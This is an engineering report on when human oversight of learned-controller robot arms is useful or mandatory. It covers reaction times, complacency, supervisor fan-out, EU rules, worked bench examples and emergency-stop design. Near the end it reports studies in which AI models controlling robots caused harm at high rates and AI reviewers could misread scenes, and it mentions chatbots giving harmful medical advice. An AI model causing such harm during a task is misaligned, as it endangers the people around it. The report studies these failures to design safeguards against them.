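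In *A visual warning system to reduce struck-by or pinning accidents*, Sammarco, Gallagher and colleagues showed 36 people videos of a coal-mining machine while giving them a second task, reading letters aloud from other screens. The participants took 1.96 s on average to notice that the machine had started to move forwards or backwards. The machine was slow and the scene was dark, so a robot in a well-lit factory may be easier to notice. But the participants only had to detect that the machine had started to move, while a worker beside a robot has to tell a wrong movement from the many right ones.

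| Experiment | Participants | What the time covers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | 12 | Reaching and pressing only | 0.11–0.17 s |
| Helander and colleagues | 9 | Seeing an expected kind of error and hitting a button | 0.25–0.40 s |
| Sugimoto and colleagues | 11 | Stopping a robot that moves the wrong way | 0.53 s |
| Sammarco and colleagues | 36 | Noticing that a machine has started to move, during another task | 1.96 s |

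Averages also leave out people who don't react at all. Etherton and Sneckenberger therefore designed the experiment in *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision* to record missed signals as well as how far the arm overran. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that the main problem may be whether technicians notice an unexpected movement at all, because their work requires so much attention.

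Newer research has added little on this point. *A Comprehensive Narrative Review of Abrupt Movements in Human–Robot Interaction* (Di Vincenzo, Digo and colleagues, 2026) found 32 relevant studies, only 13 of them on industrial robot arms. Some of those examine sudden movements by the worker, not the robot. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi), 56 people worked with a robot arm in virtual reality. Surprise and fear rose with the arm's speed, but speed affected what people reported more than how they behaved, so a frightened worker may carry on as before.

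### The distance a human press requires

Suppose a person at the illustrative bench presses the emergency stop one second after a wrong movement begins. That is slower than the attentive participants in the robot experiments but faster than the people watching the mining machine, who took nearly two seconds just to notice it. The extra second raises the reaction time in the separation formula from 0.1 s to 1.1 s:

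- **2.24 m for the person's approach**, at 1.6 m/s for 1.4 s
- **1.10 m for the robot's travel before it brakes**
- **0.15 m for the robot's stopping distance**
- **0.20 m for allowances.**

The total is 3.69 m, compared with 1.09 m for the automatic stop. Each further second adds 2.6 m. *AR-based interaction for safe human-robot collaborative manufacturing* (2019) describes a conventional arrangement with a similar distance, in which the operator stays 4 m from the moving robot and must hold down a button for it to run.

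A worker cannot take a part from the robot while standing 3.69 m away. If the worker stands still with a hand 0.5 m from the gripper and the arm moves toward it at 1.0 m/s, the gripper reaches the hand in half a second, and the worker presses the stop button half a second after that. A supervisor with a perfect view would press it no sooner.

People have more time to stop a slower arm. If someone pressed the stop button after one second, the arm at the bench, moving at 0.25 m/s, would travel 0.28 m before stopping, so a person half a metre away could stop it in time. At the 0.15 m/s used for the handover, it would still travel 0.17 m, which is too far when the hand is already beside the gripper. There, the speed and force limits have to protect the worker, because the button can only shorten the time that the arm presses against them.

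Researchers used similar calculations to question the 25 cm/s speed limit for programming a robot at close range, and Helander and colleagues call the limit arbitrary. Japanese guidance recommended 14 cm/s because a programmer's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the robot, which would move about 20 cm in 1.42 s at that speed. At 25 cm/s, it would move about 36 cm. Beauchamp recommended at most 17 cm/s for robots without an enabling device or similar switch. The limit is still 25 cm/s, so programmers depend on such a switch, which saves them from having to reach for a stop button.

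People also flinch, and a startled worker may move a hand into the arm's path. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) studied such involuntary movements in 29 people and used the results to limit the robot's speed according to its distance from the person. In a later test, the limiter avoided involuntary movements in five of six cases. This approach does not require the worker to act, so it avoids the problem of reaction time.

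### Misjudging a robot that looks harmless

People are poor judges of how close they can safely get to a slow robot. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which participants stood as near to an approaching arm as they thought was safe. At 14 cm/s, the median distance was 1.3 cm, which the arm would cover in less than a tenth of a second. At 46 cm/s, it was 19.5 cm, which the arm would cover in about 0.4 s.

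Karwowski, Parsaei and colleagues (1992), in *Estimation of Safe Distance from the Robot Arm*, tested arm speeds from 10 to 50 cm/s. Participants' ratings of danger did not differ significantly between 20 and 40 cm/s, so people may not become more careful when an arm doubles its speed within that range. Karwowski and colleagues suggest a safe programming speed between 10 and 20 cm/s.

A motionless robot can be even more misleading. In another of Nagamachi's experiments, the robot dropped a part and paused, and participants judged how dangerous it would be to pick up the part. They considered pauses of three or four seconds completely safe, whatever the arm's speed. Nagamachi concluded that they had misjudged the danger and that the robot should have been off. Helander and Karwan point out that the participants were students in a laboratory and might have been more cautious in a factory. Still,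 accident records show experienced workers reaching into machines that had only paused.

A robot may stop because of a fault, a pause command, a condition in its program or the end of its task, and these stops can look the same from outside. If a vision-language-action (VLA) model controls the arm, a technician also can't look up what the arm is waiting for.

### Watching for hours

The best evidence on how well people keep watch over long periods comes from outside robotics. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments imitating radar work, in which people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. A supervisor waiting for one dangerous movement among thousands of normal ones has a similar task, though a factory provides more variety to look at.

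Reliable automation can make people less watchful, an effect known as complacency. In a flight-simulation experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. This complacency did not appear when participants had only the engines to watch.

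If the same holds at a workbench, the worker assembling brackets is more likely to become complacent than a supervisor with no other job. Improving the VLA could also make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, because the worker would see fewer of them.

Regularly asking people whether everything is all right may not solve this. In a virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, a prompt after every third crate asked whether the robot had kept enough distance. On average, 93% of the answers were positive, compared with 78% when people chose when to comment. The prompts coincided with finished tasks, which may have encouraged positive answers. Relying on people to speak up also has a weakness, since four of the 48 people who completed the experiment gave no feedback.

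Supervisors who seldom take control may also lose the skills to do so. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next without the automation. By analogy, a robot supervisor might remember how to use the joystick but be slow to see which joint has to move to free a jammed part. Regular practice at both using the controls and working out what to move would be a reasonable precaution.

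### Hesitating to stop production

Even someone who sees a suspicious movement may not press the button. Helander and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, in which a person presses when the evidence of danger passes a threshold. Leaving out any reward for correct decisions, the best threshold is:

β = (1 − p)/p × cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed danger

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and missing a dangerous movement is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Then β is about 10, so the worker should stop the robot only if what they see is at least ten times as likely during a dangerous movement as during a safe one. If a manager's anger makes a needless stop seem five times as bad as before, β rises to 50, and the worker waits for stronger evidence while the arm keeps moving.

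People usually adjust their threshold less than this theory recommends. Helander and colleagues argue that pressure to "keep the line moving" can still cause missed stops, although they did not measure this effect. Their argument fits the events at Ajin, where supervisors watched workers enter live robot cells and did nothing. An employer can lower the threshold by making restarts quick and never blaming anyone for a needless stop.

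Social judgement can also complicate the decision to stop a robot. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which dancers improvised with robot arms while two team members watched, each with an emergency stop. When a dancer brushed their back against a robot, the person at the button watched uncomfortably. The dancers wanted close contact, and the team had discussed the danger of being overprotective. A factory supervisor could be similarly reluctant to interrupt an experienced worker who reaches past a moving arm.

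### One supervisor for several benches

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working. Researchers developed the measure for mobile robots, and Olsen and Goodrich described it in 2003. A common form of the calculation is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to help it. Together they determine fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. For example, if each robot bench runs for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5. The supervisor helps each of the five benches in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

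This works only if the calls arrive in turn. If the running and helping times vary randomly around the same averages, with many short ones and a few long ones, standard queueing formulas give about a 69% chance that a call comes while the supervisor is busy. A bench waits an average of 2.5 minutes for help to start. About 3.2 of the five benches are running at any moment, compared with four under the perfect schedule.

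Faults with a common cause are worse. If a ceiling lamp fails or a new version of the model has a flaw, all five benches may need help at the same time, and the last one waits 8 minutes. Adding staff for average demand would not prevent this.

Interaction time should include the time the supervisor needs to understand the situation. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 s to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. If finding the right bench and understanding its problem adds 30 s to each call in the example, fan-out falls from 5 to 4.2. Celebi, Kaduk and colleagues, who study how people supervise groups of small robots, cite laboratory findings that a brief cue can speed up a visual search even if it doesn't show where to look. Such a cue could help the supervisor find the right bench faster but would not shorten the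 queue.

Fan-out can also overstate how many benches one person can safely supervise. With the illustrative failure detector, each bench makes about 15 calls in an eight-hour shift. If each call takes 30 s, one supervisor could look after about 65 benches according to the formula. One supervisor may be enough to keep the robots productive, but could not watch 65 workers for signs of danger.

### Where people do make robots safer

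People are much more useful when danger develops over minutes or hours. For example, a worker may notice that brackets slip slightly more in the gripper each hour and ask for new pads before a bracket falls. A reaction time of one or two seconds makes no difference in such cases, and the safety system may have no sensor for a worn pad.

People can also recognise that something is wrong without a rule for it. In the dance workshops, a robot once played the wrong recording and moved surprisingly close to a table, and the person assigned to the emergency stop pressed it. A scanner that detects only people would not have reacted to the table. The watchers had favourable conditions, though, since stopping the robot was their main job and the two documented dances lasted about two minutes each.

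A colleague nearby can free a trapped worker. *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) describes an operator found dead with his back on a conveyor and the robot's gripper or tool pressing on his chest. Someone nearby might have cut the power sooner, although it is unclear whether that would have saved him.

Human judgement is probably best used in deciding whether to start a robot, because the person can take as long as necessary. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* cites a study of 170 cases, of which 145 involved a sudden unprogrammed start, a robot or connected machine that nobody had stopped, or uncontrolled movement. A supervisor can't react faster than an uncontrolled arm moves, but can keep everyone out until the power is off and refuse to restart the robot until everyone has left. At the illustrative bench, this means checking the space behind the clamp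 in person if the camera doesn't show it.

### Displays of the robot's next movement

A display can save time by warning people before a movement becomes obvious. Simple reaction times are about 0.25 s to something seen, 0.17 s to a sound and 0.15 s to a touch, according to *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots*. Most of the delay in the mining experiment therefore came from people failing to notice the machine, and a signal can help them notice it.

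Sammarco and colleagues fitted a mining machine with red lights that came on when it received a command to move. With flashing lights, people noticed forward and backward movements in 0.49 s, down from 1.96 s. With steady lights, they took 0.71 s. Age groups did not differ significantly.

If an arm moves all day, workers would soon stop noticing a light that flashed with every movement. The light would be more useful if it flashed only just before the arm resumes after a pause, since people tend to assume that a paused robot is safe. The signal should also come from the command that will move the motors, not from a VLA's description of its plan.

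Arntz, Eimler and Hoppe (2021), in *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication*, tested a fuller display in virtual reality. Eighty people, mostly students, spent 10 minutes making badges with a robot arm controlled by machine learning. For half of them, the robot explained its actions on a text panel, showed coloured lights and used gestures, such as pointing to the next object.

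| Average per person | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded collisions | 119 | 54 |
| Badges made | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Perceived safety, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.33 |

The group with communication worked faster and collided less than half as often, so a good display does not have to reduce output. But 119 collisions in 10 minutes is about one every five seconds, far more than anyone would tolerate from a real arm, and the relative reduction may not carry over to a factory. The experiment also can't show which of the three channels helped. Participants looked at the text panel for 253 s on average, about 42% of the session, and those who looked longer did not collide significantly less. At a real bench, that time might be better spent watching the gripper.

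*But where are you going* argues that motion is the most important cue for people near mobile robots. If the fixed arm at the bench always approached the worker from the same side, that might be a more useful cue than a written message, though a vision-language-action (VLA) model would need training or outside limits to do this consistently.

### Training people to know their limits

Experience and general training do not reliably keep people out of danger. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* describes a die-cast operator whom a robot fatally pinned against a pole in 1984. The operator had 15 years of experience in die casting and had recently taken a robotics course. One death cannot show that such courses are useless, but the operator misjudged where the robot could reach, and a course on that particular machine should cover its reach.

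*Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* proposes training aids that show people how limited their reactions are at different robot speeds. At the illustrative bench, a trainer could place a foam block half a metre from the gripper and ask each worker to stop the arm before it hits the block. An attentive worker should be able to do this at 0.25 m/s. At 1.0 m/s, the arm would need 0.25 m to stop, so the worker would have a quarter of a second to notice, decide and press the button.

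## Deciding when human override must be mandatory

People can often stop a slow robot arm in time but rarely a fast one, so requiring someone to watch the robot can protect workers at one bench but not at another. Whether a robot needs a person assigned to it depends on the residual risk of each task. "Mandatory" here means that the robot may not run unless that person, or some other arrangement, is in place.

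### What the law settles in every case

Some requirements don't depend on how the assessment turns out. In the EU, nearly every robot must have an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a replacement for them. Manufacturers must also deal with risks in a set order. They first remove or reduce the hazard through design, then add guards or protective devices, and finally tell users about the remaining risks and any training needed. An instruction to watch the arm belongs to the last step, so a manufacturer may not choose it over a scanner just to save money.

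Before a restart, the operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning that leaves people time to get out or prevent the start.

The law is much less specific about staffing. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the Machinery Regulation makes it possible to supervise autonomous machines but leaves it to other rules, technical standards and the manufacturer's instructions to specify when they need supervision and how to organise it. Member states may add their own rules to protect people who use machinery. Where they haven't, the manufacturer and the employer have to decide.

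### Contact, reaction time and safe stopping

The designer can make this decision by working through five questions, in order, for each hazardous situation that remains after design measures and safeguards.

Whether human override must be mandatory depends partly on whether the worst credible contact could still injure someone. For a learned controller, the assessment must assume that the arm could make any movement the safety functions permit while holding the sharpest and heaviest object the gripper could hold. It need not cover every coincidence, such as two independent safety functions failing in the same second. If the limits on speed, force and distance keep even this worst contact below the injury thresholds, nobody has to watch the arm to prevent such an injury.

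If contact could injure someone, the designer checks whether a person could notice the danger and act in time. The time between the first visible sign and the contact must be longer than the person's response time plus the arm's stopping time. The calculation should use a slow response, such as the 1.42 s from Sugimoto's experiment, because an average would leave slower people too little time. A worker who is busy assembling brackets should not count as someone watching the robot.

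If a person can see the danger before the robot moves, such as the wrong tool in the gripper or a colleague behind the clamp, having them approve the step beforehand is more reliable than having them watch the robot carry it out. With a vision-language-action (VLA) model, however, the person approves a task, not an exact path, so the safety functions must still limit the robot's movement.

A supervisor does not reduce the risk of an injury that happens too quickly for anyone to intervene. To reduce that risk, the designer has to improve the safeguards or keep people away from the robot.

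Stopping a robot is not always safe. A stop can pin a hand, drop a load or topple a robot that needs power to balance. In such cases the designer has to specify a different safe state and a way to free a trapped person. A robot should not work near people if it has no safe way to stop near them.

### New models, new tasks and the people exposed

When the task or the model is new, the evidence behind all the earlier answers is weaker, so it makes sense to have someone attend the robot for a limited period after a change. A statistical rule helps to set the length of that period. If n similar, independent handovers pass without an unplanned contact, the true rate of unplanned contacts per handover is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

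Six shifts at 500 handovers each give 3,000 handovers. If none involves an unplanned contact, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean one contact every two shifts. A short trial can therefore reveal only frequent faults. It can't make up for a safeguard that permits a serious injury, and the count has to start again when the model changes.

Whether override must be mandatory depends partly on who is exposed to the robot and whether they have a choice. The designer should plan for the least prepared person who could enter the area, such as a cleaner or an agency worker on a first shift. Safeguards should not be weaker for volunteers, because consenting to the risk does not make an injury less severe. People who have no choice need extra protection. Someone who would lose pay by leaving the bench, for example, needs a guaranteed right to stop the robot and somebody to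 call who can keep it stopped.

Workers are already demanding a say over robots in industrial disputes. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, workers at Hyundai voted 92% to authorise a strike and demanded a veto over robots in its factories. Strikes over a wider wage dispute followed, and in August the company and the union reached a tentative deal that included an agreement to share information on new projects, according to *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026). A right to information is much weaker than a veto, and a single worker assigned to a robot bench, without a union that can halt production, probably has even less influence.

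### Choosing the form of oversight

The table shows which form of oversight fits which answers. Each form comes on top of the legal minimum.

| Form of oversight | When to require it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated stop only | Contact stays below injury, stopping is safe, and the task and model have a good record | Anyone nearby can stop the robot |
| On-call supervisor | Contact stays below injury, but the robot may stop in a state that somebody has to check or clear | Checks the area, clears the fault and decides on the restart |
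| Attended operation | Contact could injure, but slowly enough for a dedicated watcher to prevent it; or the task or model is new | Watches one robot and has no other job |
| Approval of specific steps | The danger is recognisable before the step begins, and safety functions confine the movement afterwards | Checks the scene, then lets the robot proceed |
| Separation | Contact could injure and nobody could act in time, or the robot cannot stop safely near people | Keeps people out until the robot is in a safe state |

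The answers can differ between phases of the same job, so one robot may need several of these forms. Applying the strictest form to the whole shift would waste much of the robot's time, and workers tend to bypass barriers they see no reason for.

Attended operation is the hardest form to sustain. It conflicts with the EU's ergonomic principle against monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so it suits trials and short, unusual jobs better than routine production. An employer who needs an attendant every day for months should take this as a sign that the safeguards are inadequate.

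### The demand for a person in charge

Trade unions want a firmer rule than a case-by-case assessment. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, argues that workers must keep meaningful control over decisions affecting their work as AI systems become more autonomous, and wants workers involved in designing and introducing those systems. *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, a resolution of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), calls for a right to challenge and overturn AI decisions that affect workers' employment or well-being. ETUC wants the EU to include this "human in command" principle in its planned Quality Jobs Act, according to a statement published by industriAll Europe.

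These demands cover all AI decisions, including those about hiring and schedules. At a workbench shared with a robot, the nearest equivalent would be a named person with the power to stop the work. The obvious objection is that a right to overturn a decision does not help when a robot arm can reach the worker's hand in half a second.

The unions can reply that many decisions at the bench take minutes or hours. Somebody has to refuse a restart while a technician is inside, or take a robot out of service because its gripper has begun to slip. If nobody has clear authority to do this, production pressure will tend to keep the line running. This is a good argument for giving a named person that authority, though the supervisors at Ajin had it and did not intervene. The employer also has to protect whoever stops the line.

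Unions also want safeguards beyond human oversight. According to CEN-CENELEC's *'Don't Stop Me Now'*, the European Trade Union Confederation opposes requests from some industry associations to postpone the independent assessment of AI-based safety functions.

### Design before vigilance

Safety engineers, like EU law, rank design measures above human vigilance, because a limit on a robot's speed works just as well when the operator is tired at the end of a night shift. The experiments on reaction time and complacency support this ranking.

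A critic could object that designers can guard only against what they foresee, while a learned controller is likely to do something nobody foresaw. This objection is weak for movement, because a certified speed limit holds whatever the model does. It is stronger for the objects a robot handles. A limit calculated for a smooth bracket is wrong if the robot picks up a knife, and the worker may notice the knife when no sensor does. The ranking determines which measures come first, but the worker at the bench is still needed.

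### Certified autonomy in place of attendance

Some developers would design systems that don't need a person to take over. Elish (2019) reports in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Google's self-driving car programme changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does nearly all the driving and a person takes over in the hardest situations. If people can't take over reliably, it is better to use a design that doesn't depend on them. The EU accepts part of this reasoning, since it allows autonomous mobile machines to work without a permanent operator.

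Certification can miss problems in how people and equipment interact. Elish discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The automation behaved as designed after a mechanical failure, but the pilots did not respond correctly. Certification had covered the equipment but not its interaction with the crew. For deep learning controllers, there is no accepted way to certify even the equipment for a safety role.

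Where a limiter makes every credible contact harmless, developers can correctly argue that they only need to certify the limiter around the model, and continuous attendance adds little. This argument fails where no limiter can make contact harmless. Even a well-limited robot sometimes jams or stops against a person, so a factory that removes the attendant still needs someone on call.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

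Requiring human oversight can also do harm if the person can't carry it out. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies describe. The policies therefore give false reassurance about flawed tools and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who operate it.

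One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy work by the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that a tool that needs constant correction should be improved or withdrawn. By the same logic, a robot that would often injure people if no one supervised it should not work beside them.

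Part of Green's evidence doesn't carry over to robots. He cites studies in which judges and others who overrode an algorithm often made the decision worse, whereas a worker who stops a fixed robot arm unnecessarily usually loses only a few seconds. But his remedy would suit a factory well. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have to approve. At a factory, a safety committee that includes workers could review the justification and evidence. Green does not want to abandon human oversight, and he leaves open how much improvements in training and design could help.

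A human operator can be wrongly blamed for a failure that they could barely control. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Her cases include the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Public attention soon moved to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but her job was to keep watch through long stretches when nothing happened, which people do badly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar pattern with medical chatbots, where a nurse takes the blame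 for failing to catch a harmful recommendation.

Operators do not always become scapegoats. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Operators seem easiest to blame when they appear to have been in control. An emergency stop beside a worker makes the worker appear to have been in control, even if there was only half a second to use it.

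Removing the supervisor would not solve this problem, because investigators could just as easily blame the worker who reached in. A better remedy is for the employer to match responsibility to control by recording in advance, for each hazard, whether a person or the safety system is supposed to prevent the injury. The supervisor would then be held responsible for a careless restart but not for a robot strike that no one could have stopped.

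### The handover bench

Suppose the arm at the example bench moves at no more than 0.15 m/s near the worker and delivers sharp-edged parts in a tray, while a guard keeps the worker's face out of its path. Contact then stays within the published limits even if the arm clamps a hand. Those limits are uncertain and may permit some pain, but having a person watch the arm would not make the contact any gentler.

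Stopping is safe unless the arm is already pressing on someone, so the worker needs a brake release within reach. After a protective stop, the vision-language-action (VLA) model may choose a different movement when it resumes. The bench therefore has an emergency stop, and an on-call supervisor checks the area before any restart. After a change of model, a dedicated attendant watches the first 3,000 handovers. When the camera needs cleaning, the technician locks off the power before reaching in.

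### The same arm with a blade

Suppose the arm trims plastic parts with a knife. The European Union prohibits sharp edges on accessible parts only "insofar as their purpose allows", so the knife may be sharp. The manufacturer must still prevent dangerous contact with it or fit guards or protective devices. The Australian state regulator SafeWork NSW also includes a check for pinch points and sharp edges in its *Guidelines for safe collaborative robot design and implementation cobot workplace safety checklist*.

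If the blade's edge touches the back of the hand over 0.01 cm², the pressure limit permits a force of 1.9 N, or 3.8 N when the hand can move away. In the contact model, this limits speed to about 0.02 m/s. Even that is too high because the model covers pressing but not slicing, and the blade could injure someone at any useful speed.

A person watching the robot cannot be relied on to stop the blade in time. If the blade starts half a metre from the worker's hand and approaches at 0.25 m/s, a person who responds in one second stops it 0.22 m short of the hand, but if the response takes two seconds, the blade travels 0.53 m and cuts the hand. The decision is therefore to keep the worker and the blade apart.

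One way to separate people from the blade is to stop the arm before anyone comes within 1.09 m of it. But if the tool is a powered cutter that spins for 2 s after the stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.36 m before the cutter is harmless, and the required distance grows to 3.81 m. A guard around the trimming station takes up far less floor space. The worker collects the trimmed parts from a tray outside the guard and doesn't need to supervise the cutting.

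### A walking robot with a load

The last case is a hypothetical humanoid, 1.6 m tall and weighing 60 kg, that carries a 10 kg crate at 1.0 m/s. If it falls, its centre of mass drops about 0.8 m, which releases about 470 J, roughly 100 times the energy of the bench arm at full speed. Not all of that energy would go into a person underneath, but a serious injury is plausible.

Nobody could prevent the injury by reacting. A rigid body of that height, already leaning five degrees, takes little more than a second to reach the floor, and an emergency stop that cut the power would make the fall certain. EU law allows a better design, because it lets an emergency stop trigger protective movements where necessary. The robot could kneel and set down the crate before its motors lose power.

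The designer can estimate the room this needs by adding the reach of a fall to the separation formula. Suppose the robot needs 1.5 s and 0.5 m to kneel, and the robot and crate could land up to 2.0 m away. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, the terms are 2.56 m for the person's approach, 0.10 m for the robot's travel before it reacts, 0.50 m for kneeling, 2.00 m for the fall and 0.20 m for allowances. The total is about 5.4 m, which is more room than most factory aisles have.

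The robot should therefore have its own enclosed aisle. The European Union requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in an enclosed zone or to detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. A supervisor is on call through the remote supervisory function. Approval of a specific step is useful where the aisle crosses a walkway. The robot waits at the edge until someone has closed the walkway gates and confirmed that the crossing is empty. An attendant outside the aisle could record stumbles during the trial period, but should never have the job of catching them.

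### A specimen requirement

A requirement such as "a human shall oversee the robot" is too vague to carry out or test. A usable requirement specifies who must act, what power they have, how soon they must act, what information they get, and what happens if nobody acts. The information needs particular care. Elish recounts that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had no direct indicator of a critical water level and were misled when they inferred it from another tank. A robot supervisor who sees only a "fault cleared" message likewise has to infer the robot's actual condition.

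For the illustrative benches, the requirement could read as follows. The times are examples that the employer would have to test.

- The shift rota names one supervisor and one deputy for benches 1 to 5. Neither may start a shift without training on these robots.
- The worker, the supervisor and anyone else nearby may stop a robot at any time without giving a reason, and the employer may not penalise them for it. Only the supervisor or deputy may authorise a restart after a protective stop or an emergency stop.
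- The safety system brings the arm to a standstill within 0.4 s of detecting a person too close to it. No person has to react within that time to prevent an injury.
- The supervisor acknowledges a call within 60 s, or the system passes it to the deputy. One of them reaches the bench within five minutes.
- The call states which bench has stopped, what triggered the stop, what the robot was doing and which model version it was running. Before authorising a restart, the supervisor or deputy looks at the whole marked zone, including the space behind the clamp, and confirms that nobody has locked off the power.
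- If nobody answers, the arm stays still and keeps hold of the part. If the arm has trapped someone, an alarm sounds at the neighbouring benches immediately, and the worker can release the brake with either hand.

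## Designing the stop and takeover controls

An emergency stop has to work even when the learned controller has crashed or is giving bad commands. The stop path, the chain of parts between the button and the brakes, therefore has to be separate from that controller.

### From the button to the brake

The emergency stop button at the illustrative bench has two electrical contacts, which stay closed and carry current while the robot runs. When the worker presses the button, it forces both contacts open and latches in place. A safety controller, a small computer separate from the one that runs the VLA, detects that the current has stopped. It makes the motor drives slow the arm, then removes their ability to turn the motors. Springs press the brakes onto the joints unless an electric current holds them off, so the brakes close when the power is cut. A broken wire in the button's circuit also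 interrupts its current and stops the arm the same way.

The arm takes 0.1 s to react to the button. Suppose the contacts account for 0.01 s of this, the safety controller for 0.04 s and the drives for 0.05 s. If the designer adds a network link that takes another 0.1 s, the arm travels an extra 0.10 m at full speed before it starts to slow.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

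| Stop category | How the arm stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system cuts the power at once, and the brakes stop the arm | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm to a standstill | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm to a standstill | On |

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* points out that people often treat "emergency stop" and "stop category" as the same thing. The category describes only how the machine comes to rest, so a protective stop has a category too. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, allows category 0 or 1 and leaves the choice to the risk assessment.

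A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but it can be rough. If the brakes take 0.05 s to close after the power is cut, an unsupported arm could drop about 1 cm, enough to crush a fingertip under the gripper.

Category 1 is gentler, but it relies on the drives to slow the arm. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* pairs category 0 with the drive function "safe torque off" (STO) and category 1 with SS1-t, which cuts the power after a set time. Suppose that time is 0.35 s and a faulty drive keeps the arm moving at 1.0 m/s until then. The arm travels 0.10 m during the reaction, 0.35 m before the power is cut and perhaps 0.15 m under the brakes. The total is 0.60 m, compared with 0.25 m without the delay. A safety function that monitors the slowing and cuts the power early if the arm fails to slow avoids most of the extra distance.

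For the illustrative bench, category 1 with monitored slowing is a sensible choice for the emergency stop. Category 2 suits protective stops during handovers, because cutting the power hundreds of times a shift would wear the brakes and delay the work. As with monitored standstill, the system should cut the power if the arm moves after stopping or a drive develops a fault.

### Pressing, resetting and restarting

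ISO 13850 has the same rules on latching and release as EU law. It also requires that a single human action must trigger the stop, and that the stop must override every other function without impairing other protection, such as the means of releasing a trapped person.

ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without considering the consequences. Workers have a reason to hesitate if pressing it makes the arm drop its part or leads to a 20-minute recovery, and even a half-second delay matters at this bench.

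After an emergency stop at the bench, the restart could go as follows:

1. The button stays latched, and start commands have no effect.
2. The supervisor checks the marked zone.
3. Someone releases the button by hand, which permits a restart but does not begin one.
4. The supervisor gives a separate start command from a place with a view of the whole zone.
5. The robot deletes any movements the VLA had planned before the stop, takes a new picture and begins at low speed.

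If old commands remain in memory, the arm may jump towards a place where the worker's hand now is.

ISO warns that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start, so a technician still has to lock off the power before cleaning a camera.

### Keeping the learned controller out of the stop path

Sending the stop signal to the computer that runs the VLA and programming it to halt the arm could save money, but one fault could then both cause a dangerous movement and disable the stop. For example, if the computer freezes while the drives are carrying out its last command, pressing the button would do nothing.

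Delay is another problem, because a large model takes a varying amount of time to compute and may send the drives a run of movements lasting a second or more. If the software checks for a stop only between runs, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s could travel a metre before it responds. The separation distance would have to allow for the longest possible delay, which is hard to establish for a busy general-purpose computer.

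Developers may update the model every few weeks, and each new version could slow or break the stop. A stop path separate from the model stays the same when the model changes.

The stop path also can't depend on the model to recognise its own mistakes, since it can be confidently wrong. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, warns that the hardware controllers may not detect such a failure until later.

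Some developers add more AI to check the commands. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as robot controllers on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, and found generally high harm rates. Having a separate decision model review each task, action and irreversible step reduced harm for all six. Such a reviewer could prevent bad commands, but it is also a model and can misread a scene, so the stop path should be outside both the reviewer and the VLA.

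### Two channels and their performance level

A single failed part should not disable the stop, so designers duplicate the signal path from the stop button to the drives. The button has two contacts, each with its own wire to the safety controller, so if one contact welds shut, the other still stops the arm. Two processors inside the controller read both wires and check each other's results. Each processor has its own output to the drives, and either output alone can remove the motors' torque.

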